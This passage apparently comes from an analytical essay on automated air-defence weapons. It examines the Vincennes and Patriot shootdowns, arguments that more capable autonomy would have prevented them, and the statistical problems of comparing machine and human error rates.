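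Ding thinks investigators are more likely to make the opposite mistake. He counted over 70 references to Rogers in the Fogarty report and none to RCA. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the organisations that developed the software accountable. He suggests that military investigators may avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

A design fault does not necessarily clear anyone of blame, since several people can share responsibility for one accident. It is fairer to judge each of them by what they could have known and done. The adviser on the Vincennes could have checked the altitude on his own console, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable way to check the software's classification. The design fault increases the responsibility of officials who knew from tests that Patriot misclassified objects and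 did not warn its crews.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for the theory. After almost any accident, someone can describe a display or procedure that would have prevented it, so evidence from before the accident is much more persuasive. There is plenty of such evidence for Patriot, whose classification and IFF problems had both appeared in tests and exercises.

The evidence on Aegis is weaker. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, published a critical report on weapons testing three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown, based on interviews that had ended in March 1988. The auditors found that Aegis crews could work out roughly when and from where simulated attacks would come. Such trials could easily miss problems that appear under stress, but this finding was not a warning about altitude displays or track numbers. Jaffe objected to the altitude display years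 before the accident, but he described the dispute to Ding in 2023, 35 years after the shootdown. Crowe's 1988 recommendation supports Jaffe's idea, though it also came after the shootdown. A stronger test would put comparable crews through the same simulated encounter, using either the old or the new displays, and compare their errors.

Design faults do not settle whether governments should ban autonomous weapons. A supporter of automation could argue that software should do more, such as warning a crew when a spoken report contradicts the radar. A supporter of strict limits could reply that armed forces that leave known faults in place for years should not give such systems more authority. The Defense Science Board wanted both better software and displays for Patriot and more operator control. Ding recommends reforming procurement so that operators try early versions and developers revise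 them repeatedly.

The case for relying on better design depends on whether armed forces will change how they buy weapons. Ding is sceptical, because established contractors benefit from the current system and a Software Engineering Institute assessment found that the Pentagon's practice lagged well behind its enthusiasm for newer methods. Hawley saw a similar reluctance in the Patriot programme, where developers and testers often dismissed problems with human performance as training matters to fix later, and most were never addressed. Repeatedly revising a weapon can also introduce new faults while fixing old ones, and each version needs testing. Ding accepts that continuous updates without fixed requirements may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

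ARI has proposed that suppliers be made to prove, before they win a contract, that people can oversee their systems. This would address part of this problem. To catch faults like those in Patriot, the proof would have to come from trials with ordinary crews, confusing targets and false alarms. Governments could require such trials whether or not they banned some autonomous weapons.

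## Would more capable autonomy have prevented the shootdowns?

Some defenders of autonomous weapons want more than better displays. They argue that because people made fatal mistakes in all three shootdowns, a sufficiently good machine acting in their place might have prevented the deaths. Whether this counterfactual claim is true depends on which part of the machine's job one imagines improving.

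### Who makes the claim

Arkin cites the Vincennes by name in a paper on ethical military robots, where he lists reasons why robots might behave better than soldiers. One reason concerns scenario fulfillment, the distortion under stress that may have led the crew to report that the aircraft was descending. Arkin writes that robots "need not be vulnerable to such patterns of behavior" and that they could combine information from more sources, much faster, before using lethal force. The argument goes back at least to February 2008, when the personal blog lemonodor (2008) quoted an almost identical passage.

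Arkin (2020) argues only in general terms in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*. He expects robots eventually to outperform soldiers because they can have better sensors, feel no anger and take risks that a person would not, but he wants them to work with soldiers rather than replace them. He also wants a moratorium until the weapons are shown to be safe and effective, and would accept a ban if they cannot reduce civilian harm.

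Larry Lewis made a related argument that year in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to the long extract in Slashdot's *Killer Robots Reconsidered*, he had analysed more than 1,000 incidents in which civilians died and found that soldiers generally made one of two mistakes. They either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. He says AI could help prevent both. In the extract, he relies on this pattern and mentions neither the Vincennes nor Patriot, although he discusses the F/A-18 shootdown in his work for CNA.

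The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW, does not mention either system. It lists five ways autonomous functions could protect civilians: weapons that disable themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better estimates of an attack's effects, automated targeting and engagement, and less need for troops to fire immediately in self-defence.

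### Better perception is different from authority to fire

"More capable autonomy" can mean that a machine perceives a situation better and gives people better advice, or that it is allowed to fire without their approval. Evidence for better perception and advice doesn't necessarily support letting the machine fire without approval.

When a machine recommends whether to fire and a person decides, removing the person changes the outcome only if the two would have disagreed. It prevents a mistake if the machine was right and the person would have overruled it, and causes one if the machine was wrong and the person would have noticed. If both were wrong, the aircraft is shot down either way. Anyone who claims that giving the machine authority to fire would have prevented a shootdown therefore needs a case in which the machine judged the target correctly and a person overruled it.

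Scharre describes a case in which a person corrected an error at the last moment. In April 1999, the crew of a US F-15E launched a remotely steered weapon at coordinates in Serbia where they expected to find a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the weapon's infrared image became clear and showed what looked like a church steeple. The weapons officer diverted the weapon into an empty field. The clearer image prevented the attack only because the officer could still steer the weapon.

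A machine could also have the power to withhold fire. A commenter on the Slashdot extract suggested that a person should pick the target and the weapon should fire only if its software confirmed the target. Lewis's example in the extract is a munition that deactivates itself if it does not detect its intended target. The United States cites a Pentagon requirement that weapons unable to complete an attack in the intended time should stop or request further human input. These are forms of autonomy and may well save lives, but because they restrain attacks that people have begun, they do not show that a machine should be able to begin one.

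Much of the American evidence on automated engagement is about accuracy. One example in the paper is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which withstood hundreds of US sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Greater accuracy would not have saved Flight 655 or the Tornado, because the missiles hit the aircraft the crews had chosen.

Lewis's evidence is mainly about perception and communication. In the CNA (2018) paper on human control, he describes an attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. A US drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and took them for enemy forces. Imagery analysts had told the crew that children were present, but the ground troops who had to decide whether to attack did not know. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. Software that could not fire weapons might have prevented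 the attack by sending the analysts' report directly to the ground troops. Lewis asks the CCW to consider systems that help find and identify targets but leave the final decision to someone else.

*Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies 2023) cites a later report by Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski to make a similar point, that AI could give attack planners more information about how civilians in the area normally live.

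### The three shootdowns compared

In the table below, "better perception" means software interprets the available data more accurately and advises the crew, who still decide. "Firing authority" means the equipment of the time could launch without approval. The last three rows are judgments about what would probably have happened.

| Question | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the sensor data right? | Yes on the airliner's climb and civil code; a separate IFF indicator misled the crew | The radar tracked a real aircraft, but its IFF was silent | Disputed: a real jet or a false track |
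| Was the machine's classification right? | Aegis did not classify the aircraft | No, it chose "anti-radiation missile" | No, it chose "ballistic missile" |
| What did people add? | A false F-14 label, false reports of a descent and the decision to fire | Approval of the machine's error | An order to ready the launchers, without checking the track |
| Better perception alone | Probably no shootdown, if the captain believed it | Perhaps no shootdown, with tighter missile criteria | Probably no shootdown if Patriot had misclassified the jet; uncertain if the track was false |
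| Firing authority alone | No benefit, and perhaps an earlier launch | The same result, perhaps sooner | The same result |
| Both | Probably no shootdown, because of the better perception | Perhaps no shootdown, for the same reason | As with better perception alone |

The Vincennes is the strongest case for the claim that more capable autonomy would have prevented the shootdowns, because the ship's main Aegis computers held the correct data. Software could have combined the civil transponder code, the steady climb and the position inside an air corridor, marked the contact as a probable airliner, and warned the crew that the reports of a descent were wrong.

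Some of the other evidence would have wrongly suggested a hostile aircraft. The flight was 27 minutes late, so a strict comparison with the timetable might have found no match. It had taken off from an airfield that fighters also used, and it did not answer the ship's warnings. Programmers would have had to decide in advance how much weight to give each fact. The captain would also have had to accept the software's conclusion, and he fired after acknowledging an officer's suggestion that the aircraft might be commercial.

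If the captain would have ignored a correct warning, overruling him would have saved lives. But that would have required a machine that could refuse to fire. Allowing the machine to launch without him would not have helped, and it might have made matters worse, because the Aegis of 1988 could not tell an airliner from a fighter. A machine programmed to follow the captain's stated plan would have fired at the 20-mile mark, at least a minute before he did.

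Arkin's point about scenario fulfillment is also weaker than it looks. Stress does not affect software, but software can still fit new data to the wrong pattern, as Patriot did when its broad missile criteria led it to classify the Tornado as a missile.

The Tornado shootdown is the weakest case for the claim that more capable autonomy would have helped. The system misidentified the aircraft and the crew approved the error, so removing their approval would have changed nothing except perhaps the timing. Launching earlier would not have helped, because according to the British inquiry the software would probably have corrected itself if the crew had waited. Narrower criteria for identifying threats might have prevented the shootdown, but they would have made the system more accurate without making it more autonomous.

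Another of Arkin's arguments fits the Tornado shootdown better. He says that robots can act conservatively because they have no right of self-defence and a commander can sacrifice them. The United States similarly argues that robotic systems can keep troops farther from danger and give them time to be patient. The Patriot crew fired because it thought a missile was coming at its own position. With nobody at the site, commanders could have set the battery to hold fire on doubtful targets, even at the risk of losing its radar. They might still have refused to take that risk, because the battery also protected others from ballistic missiles. In any case, the argument supports moving people out of danger, and a crew in a safe place could be just as patient while still approving every launch.

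Connecting two tracks might have been enough to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. If Lewis is right that Patriot misclassified the jet, attaching the E-3 early-warning aircraft's friendly label to Patriot's own track could have stopped the launch. If the track was false, as Hawley and Scharre believe, the crew would only have learned from the label that a friendly jet was nearby. Joining tracks automatically also has risks, as the Vincennes case suggests, where the airliner's track number changed.

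Lewis has given two versions of what the operator did. The March 2018 CNA paper describes the launch as automatic, but *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis 2018), published that August, says the system recommended the target and the operator approved it. The first paper treats the incident as an example of fallible human judgment, and the second as an example of overconfidence in a machine. The difference matters for responsibility, but neither version supports giving the machine authority to fire, since it could already fire by itself in the first and a person approved its mistaken recommendation in the second.

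The August paper also cites air defence as a setting where machines can already distinguish certain targets by how they move. This may be true of many targets, but by Lewis's own account Patriot mistook a returning jet for a ballistic missile, which flies very differently.

### The same argument about other attacks

Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* applies the argument to Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, claiming that a modern autonomous weapon could have sent an IFF query and identified the airliner in 50 milliseconds. Speed was not the main difficulty in the earlier cases. Flight 655 had transmitted the correct civil code for minutes, and the Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF had failed. A reply protects an aircraft only if the person or software receiving it treats it as a reason not to fire. A fast query might still have helped in the case of Flight 17, because the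 crew that shot it down was working without its usual radar and command vehicles. But that crew could have used the answer too, so the example supports better identification without showing whether a person or a machine should decide to fire.

A similar dispute followed the missile strike on an Iranian elementary school in late February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the toll at an estimated 120 children, while Lawfare reports at least 175 dead, mainly schoolgirls. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, officials failed to notice subtle changes in satellite images, an error AI would be unlikely to make. Analysts also either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to a database.

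If that account is right, software that compared images or searched public records might have saved the children without needing permission to attack. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, describes an analyst's note that was missed and computer systems that did not share data, which resembles the gap between the E-3 and Patriot in 2003. An autonomous weapon that relied on the same incomplete database could have hit the same building. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's target-selection process, whether or not AI was part of it.

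### Patriot with no operator to stop it

Scharre uses the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. He asks what would have happened in 2003 if Patriot had been fully autonomous, so that no one could watch it and halt it after the first mistake. He thinks the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was so rare that it probably would not have recurred, but that the Tornado's combination of a wrong classification and a silent IFF could have, given enough encounters between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft. As evidence he cites the mistaken "firings" in training and the American F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot battery's radar after it locked onto his aircraft.

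Scharre concludes that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. The system had no way to detect that it had hit one. People who learned of the first loss could change how they used the weapon, but the software would have kept applying the same criteria.

This is a plausible account of the danger, but the number of extra losses depends on how long it would have taken someone to intervene. The two Patriot shootdowns were eleven days apart. There might have been few additional losses or none if commanders could have switched off an autonomous battery within hours, but many if they could not have reached it for weeks. A Patriot battery is also much easier to find and shut down than a drone that has lost contact with its base. The F-16 incident adds only a little support, because a radar lock does not prove that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for a missile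 or was about to fire.

Scharre's example better supports having a reliable way to shut a system down than any particular arrangement at the operator's console. It also does not show that a person must approve each launch, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had approved the launch. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire. That decision came from outside the batteries, and it depended on someone learning what had happened and being able to stop the weapon.

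Arkin and Scharre each imagine a version of events that suits their argument. Arkin imagines a machine that avoids human distortion without adding errors of its own. Scharre assumes that Patriot would make the same errors, but without people who could respond to them. Scharre's assumption is safer because those errors had already happened, while Arkin's machine did not exist.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

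A fair comparison would give the people and the machine the same rules of engagement. The captain of the Vincennes was allowed to fire on an aircraft that seemed to threaten his ship, even if it was unidentified. Admiral Crowe believed that the airliner would have looked threatening even without the false reports. If he was right, an accurate machine under the same rules might also have fired. A machine with stricter rules might not have fired, but the improvement would be due to the rules, since a captain following them might have held fire too.

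Following rules perfectly does not guarantee safety either. In the CNA paper, Lewis cites a study in which self-driving cars were five times more likely than conventional vehicles to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but did not anticipate bad human driving. An airliner that does not answer a warning poses a similar problem, because the pilot may have a harmless reason that the rules do not cover.

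Imagining a better machine in a single past encounter can leave out how an enemy might adapt to it over years of use. A machine that never fired on a climbing aircraft with a civil code would have spared Flight 655, but once Iran learned of this rule, its fighters could have climbed and transmitted civil codes too. Programmers would then have faced much the same choice as the captain, between sparing possible airliners and protecting the ship. They would have had more time to decide, but would have known less about the particular aircraft.

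The comparison must also assume that a more capable machine would make realistic errors. Lewis warns that consistent data may still suggest something false, which he calls "clearly problematic for an autonomous system". He suggests checking such data against information from other systems. This can be difficult. In the Tornado shootdown, the flight profile and the lack of an IFF response both suggested a missile, and the Patriot crew had no other source to check.

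With these things held fixed, the claim about better perception largely holds. It is convincing for the Vincennes, plausible for the F/A-18 if Patriot misclassified the jet, and weaker for the Tornado. The claim about firing authority fails in all three cases, because no one overruled a machine that had correctly identified the aircraft.

Other arguments for such authority are mostly about speed. Scharre notes that human players can improve a chess program's choices in a slow game but add nothing when they have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. He compares this with defending against a large volley of missiles, and expects that people will need more time to add anything as computers improve. This could justify automatic fire against real missiles, but slow human decisions did not cause any of the three shootdowns, and more time to check would have helped in each.

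Giving automated weapons the authority to fire could still have helped indirectly. The United States argues that automatic guns against rockets and mortars give commanders more time to decide how to respond. In principle, a captain who trusts a gun to stop an incoming missile can wait longer before firing at an aircraft that might launch one. The Vincennes case provides little evidence either way, because the inquiry did not establish whether having Phalanx guns affected how long the captain was willing to wait.

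## Comparing automated weapons with human error rates

Three accidents cannot show whether automated weapons make more mistakes than people. That comparison requires error rates for both the machines and the people who would otherwise do the same job. Critics of autonomous weapons often give examples of machines failing and assume that a person would have done better. At a GGE meeting in 2017, one observer worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent combatant was mentally ill. Larry Lewis, in his CNA paper on human control, notes that US soldiers in Afghanistan killed people on several occasions who seemed threatening but turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

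Likewise, lists of human errors do not show that a machine would make fewer. Patriot is a good place to start because published counts for 2003 cover both its mistakes and its opportunities to make them.

### Patriot's error rate, calculated two ways

US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so Hawley gives a fratricide rate of 18 percent, which he calls unacceptable.

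Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) in the same war, according to the Defense Science Board. The two shootdowns amount to 4.9 per 100,000 sorties, or one in every 20,500. The first figure makes Patriot look dangerous and the second makes it look very safe, although both describe the same two accidents.

The two figures measure different things. The 18 percent is the share of Patriot's engagements that were mistakes, which matters to a commander judging whether a battery has fired at the right target. The 4.9 per 100,000 is roughly a pilot's risk of being shot down on one flight.

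The share of mistaken engagements also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been 2 in 92, or about 2 percent, but Patriot would have been no better at recognising aircraft. The period chosen also affects the share. Adding Patriot's engagements from the 1991 Gulf War would lower the 18 percent, because no aircraft was shot down by friendly fire in that war, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress.

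Eleven engagements are also too few to establish a rate. Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For 2 mistakes in 11, the bottom of the range is the rate *p* at which two or more mistakes would have only a 2.5 percent chance of occurring:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹¹ − 11*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 2.3 percent.

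The top is the rate at which two or fewer mistakes would have only a 2.5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)¹¹ + 11*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 55*p*²(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 51.8 percent.

The record is therefore consistent with a weapon that picks the wrong target once in 44 engagements, and also with one that is wrong more than half the time. This range is probably too narrow, because the method assumes that every engagement carried the same independent risk. The two shootdowns came within eleven days of each other and involved crews with the same training.

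The sortie figure has a different weakness because it includes many flights that never came within Patriot's reach. The batteries served in eight countries, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). If only one flight in ten passed within reach, the rate would be 49 per 100,000. But one aircraft could pass several batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft "in the millions". The Board may have multiplied 41,000 flights by the 60 or so batteries, which gives about 2.5 million but assumes that every flight was visible to every battery.

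| Two shootdowns as a share of | Calculation | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 2 ÷ 11 | 18 percent | 2.3 to 51.8 percent |
| Sorties within reach, if one in ten | 2 ÷ 4,100 | 49 per 100,000 | 6 to 176 per 100,000 |
| All coalition sorties | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 4.9 per 100,000 | 0.6 to 17.6 per 100,000 |
| Possible sightings | 2 ÷ 2.5 million | 0.08 per 100,000 | 0.01 to 0.3 per 100,000 |

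None of these rates includes missiles that Patriot failed to stop. The Army reported that Patriot intercepted all nine missiles it engaged. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who found 23 Iraqi launches in an Army report. She subtracted the nine intercepts, one missile that blew itself up and four that were out of range, and concluded that Patriot should have intercepted the remaining nine. By that count, Patriot intercepted 50 percent of the missiles it should have. The Defense Science Board counted only missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and found that Patriot had engaged all of them.

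Any comparison should include missed threats, because a battery could avoid hitting friendly aircraft simply by never firing. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that very strict measures against friendly fire could raise total casualties if they let the enemy do more damage.

### How often people hit their own side

Lewis reports that fratricide accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 percent, during major combat in Iraq in 2003. This figure is not directly comparable to Patriot's 18 percent, which is a share of engagements rather than casualties.

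Lewis does not explain in the CNA paper how he compiled the count. The 109 are probably deaths, since a single firefight at Nasiriyah left 18 Marines dead and 17 wounded. The 19 is uncertain because of the same firefight. Lewis says US fire killed at least ten Marines there, but according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), investigators confirmed that enemy fire had killed eight of the 18 and could not determine what killed the other ten. If those ten are among Lewis's 19, the firm total is nine of 109, or 8 percent.

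Friendly fire also makes up a larger share of a force's casualties when the enemy inflicts few. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 US combat deaths, or 24 percent. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 3 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the 35 deaths equal less than 1 percent of the number of enemy soldiers killed, which was at least 20,000.

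Patriot would score 100 percent on Lewis's measure, the worst possible result, because the nine missiles it engaged killed nobody in the coalition and Patriot itself caused all three coalition deaths in those encounters. The percentage would have been lower if Patriot had failed to stop some of those missiles and they had killed coalition personnel.

Military writers long estimated that friendly fire caused about 2 percent of casualties in earlier wars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* cites a 1982 study by an Army officer, Charles Shrader, who examined 269 incidents and put the share at less than 2 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this far too low, because every detailed medical survey available had found a much higher share.

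| War | Share from friendly fire | How investigators counted |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13 percent of deaths, 14 percent of wounded | A doctor examined his battalion's wounded and interviewed soldiers after battles |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15 percent of deaths, 11 percent of wounded | A survey of casualties in two divisions; autopsies on some of the dead gave 24 percent |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | At least 11 percent of casualties | A count of injuries from four weapons that almost certainly only US and allied troops had |
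| Gulf War, 1991 | 24 percent of deaths, 15 percent of wounded | Official investigations, which traces from US tank rounds made easier |
| Iraq, 2003 | 17 percent of casualties, or 8 percent without the Nasiriyah deaths | Lewis's count |

The 1991 friendly-fire figure was high partly because friendly fire had become easier to detect. US tanks fired depleted-uranium rounds, which left a distinctive trace on whatever they hit. Automated weapons could be at a similar disadvantage in a comparison with people, because their errors may be better recorded. The Aegis system recorded the Vincennes shootdown second by second, but there is no such record of where a soldier aims a rifle.

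None of these surveys shows how often soldiers who open fire hit their own side. The closest figure in the Office of Technology Assessment's report comes from the Army's National Training Center in California, where 3.6 percent of simulated artillery missions hit friendly forces. Only about a third of the missions hit anything, and about one in ten of those hit friendly forces. Both rates fall inside the interval for Patriot's 18 percent, so the 2003 record is too small to show that Patriot made more mistakes per engagement than artillery crews do in training, even ignoring the differences between the two tasks.

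Lewis writes that misidentification caused about half of all civilian casualties from US operations in Afghanistan. This is his best-known figure about civilians, but it is a share of casualties, not an error rate either. In these cases troops deliberately attacked someone they had mistaken for a fighter. In Kunar province in 2011, for example, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men and killed one of the girls. The figure comes from analyses of US operations that separated such cases from collateral damage, in which an attack on a valid target also harms civilians nearby.

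The share of civilian harm due to misidentification helps commanders decide what to fix, but it doesn't show how often soldiers misidentify people. A share of one half could come from a hundred attacks or a hundred thousand. If more accurate bombs reduced collateral damage, the share would rise even if soldiers misidentified no more people than before.

### Accidents that count on both sides

A comparison also needs a rule for classifying accidents as human or machine error. Lewis lists the F/A-18 shootdown among his examples of fallible human judgment, whereas *Machine Failing* uses it as a case of flawed software development. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) treats the Tornado shootdown as an engineering failure and warns that similar misclassifications could be hidden in an AI system's training data. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes both Patriot losses to "a complex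 mix of human and machine failures". This is the best description, but it leaves unclear whether to count the losses as human or machine errors.

Classifying the F/A-18 shootdown as human error would halve Patriot's rate to 1 in 11, or 9 percent. The F/A-18's pilot, Nathan White, was an American killed by friendly fire in Iraq in 2003, so he is presumably one of Lewis's 19. If so, comparing Patriot's 18 percent with Lewis's 17 percent probably counts his death as both a machine error and a human error.

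The 1991 baseline has the same problem. Seven of the 35 deaths occurred when a Maverick missile malfunctioned after a pilot had fired it, and an eighth when a HARM anti-radiation missile struck a radar unit. Another HARM failed to find its intended target and locked onto an American radar, wounding two soldiers. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Army's narrower definition treats casualties from faulty missiles as accidents, not fratricide. Nearly a quarter of the deaths in this supposed record of human error may therefore be due as much to equipment as to people.

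It would be better to compare people and equipment together. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley argues that the Army should analyse and test "the manned system in its organizational context", because testing hardware without its crew gives a biased picture. After 2003 the Army added a Patriot setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Researchers could compare crews using this setting with similar crews using automatic mode. Since the radar and software would be the same, any difference in mistakes would probably come from the consent step. Nobody would have to decide whether a particular accident was the crew's fault.

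### Exposure, difficulty and near misses

Even well-defined error rates can mislead if people and machines do different work. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that armed forces most need autonomy in the conditions where current AI is most fragile, such as when communications fail. If commanders use autonomous weapons mainly in such conditions, the weapons will have a worse record than people even if they are equally good at the same task. Lewis recommends starting with easier settings, such as undersea warfare and air defence, where civilians are rare or easy to recognise. Weapons introduced this way would have a better record than soldiers in a crowded city, even if they were no better at the same task.

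Lewis gives one comparison of actual rates, from a study in Afghanistan that found drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft. People were flying the drones remotely, so the result is not evidence about autonomy, but it surprised those who had expected good cameras and precise weapons to protect civilians. Lewis blames complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing, and limits the finding to that period and setting. He does not say in the CNA paper whether the rate is per strike or per flight, or whether the two kinds of aircraft had similar missions. The tenfold difference is a strong reason to check assumptions about precise weapons, though it does little to show that the drones themselves were at fault.

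The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. Lewis first uses the study of self-driving cars to question whether such cars will make roads safer, and later says they are less likely than human drivers to cause an accident. The study supports both points, because the cars crashed more often than ordinary ones but were never at fault.

A more recent air-defence accident shows how much such choices can change a count. In December 2024 the Gettysburg, a US cruiser with the Aegis system, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), one missile destroyed the first jet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The pilot of the second jet dodged the other missile, which passed within one or two aircraft lengths. The ship's IFF equipment had failed five times in the preceding five hours,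 and the crew had not reported this to the strike group. The accident would count as zero deaths, one lost aircraft or two unintended engagements, depending on the measure.

Patriot's combat record leaves out near misses in exercises. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Human near misses are probably even harder to count, because a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter but decides not to shoot may never learn of the error.

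Armed forces do not always want precise figures either. During the Gulf War, a Marine Corps spokesman defended counting friendly-fire deaths together with other combat deaths, saying that separating them might not help the public or the families. Brad Washabaugh, a retired Marine colonel whose battalion lost a driver to friendly fire in that war, now thinks he should have demanded a single accepted definition and accurate reporting in his 1992 study.

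The Gettysburg accident and the mistaken downing of three American F-15Es by Kuwaiti air defences in 2026 are not enough to calculate an error rate. That would also require knowing how many friendly aircraft the same crews correctly left alone and how many real threats they missed. For AI systems that recommend ground targets, it would also require independent evidence of what each target was. If analysts check a recommendation against the same faulty database that produced it, they may record a mistake as a success.

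### Lewis's proposal and the problem with averages

Lewis wants states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons cause inadvertent engagements, his term for unintended attacks on civilians or friendly forces. He suggests that if autonomous weapons had the lower rate, the law might require their use in some circumstances. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons, and choosing one that spared more civilians could be such a precaution. Lewis also cites the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who see no moral dilemma in using autonomous weapons that pose less risk to non-combatants than human soldiers do.

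The proposal is better than exchanging anecdotes, and the evidence could go against either side. Its main weakness is that an average can hide rare disasters, such as the common-mode failures that Scharre fears in weapons with identical software.

Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons and each attacks one target a day. When a person approves every attack, each attack has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong target. The army averages one wrongful attack a day and rarely makes more than four. If the weapons are fully autonomous, they make no mistakes except on an average of one day in 2,000, when a shared fault makes all 1,000 attack the wrong targets. The autonomous weapons average half a wrongful attack a day, so they would do better in Lewis's comparison over the long run.

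The autonomous version would probably look even better during the first year, because the chance that the fault would not appear in 365 days is (1 − 1/2,000)³⁶⁵, or about 83 percent. In that case, the army would have a perfect record and no warning that the system could make 1,000 wrongful attacks in a day.

The example assumes that the shared fault exists and that nobody can stop it. If commanders could shut the weapons down after ten wrongful attacks, the worst day would have ten instead of 1,000. That is still more than the army with human approval makes on almost any day, but the autonomous weapons would average only one wrongful attack every 200 days. A lower average is therefore a much better argument for weapons that a person can quickly switch off than for weapons that operate out of contact.

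### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give each arrangement of crew and machine the same targets, information, time and rules for opening fire. Researchers would record every friendly or civilian object that came within reach, every threat that got through and every near miss. They would report the worst outcomes separately from the average.

Combat is unlikely to provide enough data to compare error rates. Suppose that one air-defence system shoots down 5 friendly aircraft per 100,000 flights and another shoots down half as many. By a standard statistical formula, about 940,000 flights would have to pass within reach of each system to give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. For each system, that is about 23 times the number of sorties in the 2003 war, and conditions would have to stay similar throughout.

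Exercises and simulators can supply more cases, including deliberately confusing ones. At the National Training Center, vehicles and soldiers carry lasers and detectors that record who shot whom, so researchers can find mistakes participants never noticed. An air-defence simulation could show the same flights to crews with different levels of automation, add failed IFF replies and false tracks, and record what each crew fired on.

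The results would still differ from those in war. Friendly direct fire destroyed at least 1 percent of the vehicles that visiting units lost at the training center, far below the share in the Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that the share was lower because dust could block the lasers and because the expert opposing force destroyed so many vehicles that friendly fire was a small part of the total. Such trials are therefore more useful for ranking two arrangements under the same conditions than for predicting how many people either would kill by mistake.

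## Whether failures of rule-based weapons tell us about machine learning

Engineers wrote Patriot's classification criteria by hand, whereas many newer recognition systems use machine learning, in which software derives its criteria from examples. Even a precise error rate for Patriot would therefore be of little use in estimating how often the newer systems fail. Writers who cite the 2003 shootdowns as a warning about AI are arguing by analogy, and the analogy holds for only some causes of the shootdowns.

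### What the analogy has to show

The argument has this form:

1. Patriot had a certain feature.
2. That feature helped cause a shootdown.
3. A machine-learning weapon has the same feature.
4. The machine-learning weapon may therefore fail in a similar way.

The argument depends mainly on the second statement. Patriot and a newer system may both travel by truck, but that similarity is irrelevant because the trucks did not cause a shootdown. The argument also supports only the modest conclusion that a similar failure is possible, not that it is likely, and a new safeguard could prevent it.

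Brookings moves quickly from Patriot's difficulty in identifying targets to the difficulty of getting accurate training data for machine learning, although Patriot had no training data. The two share a more general problem, which is that developers prepare a classifier for one set of conditions and armed forces use it in another. The comparison is valid at that level, but it can't be used to predict which conditions will confuse a learned system, or how badly.

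Hawley suspected that enthusiasts for newer automation believed "that old stuff doesn't apply". He agrees that the technology is improving, but his lessons are mostly about the people who supervise it, so they could hold even if the new software made different mistakes.

### How each kind of software classifies a target

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. A flight profile includes speed, altitude and trajectory. The ministry's summary gives no thresholds, so the numbers in this example are invented.

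| Measurement | Broad rule for "anti-radiation missile" | Returning jet | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 200 metres per second | 240 metres per second | Over 600 metres per second |
| Altitude | Below 20,000 metres | 5,500 metres | Below 20,000 metres |
| Trajectory | Descending towards the battery | Descending towards an airfield behind the battery | Descending towards the battery |
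| IFF | No reply | No reply, because of a fault | No reply |

The jet meets every condition of the broad rule, so the software classifies it as a missile. The narrower rule would exclude the jet because of its speed, but would also miss a real missile flying at 500 metres per second. Anyone who reads the broad rule can see why it failed and which other aircraft would meet it.

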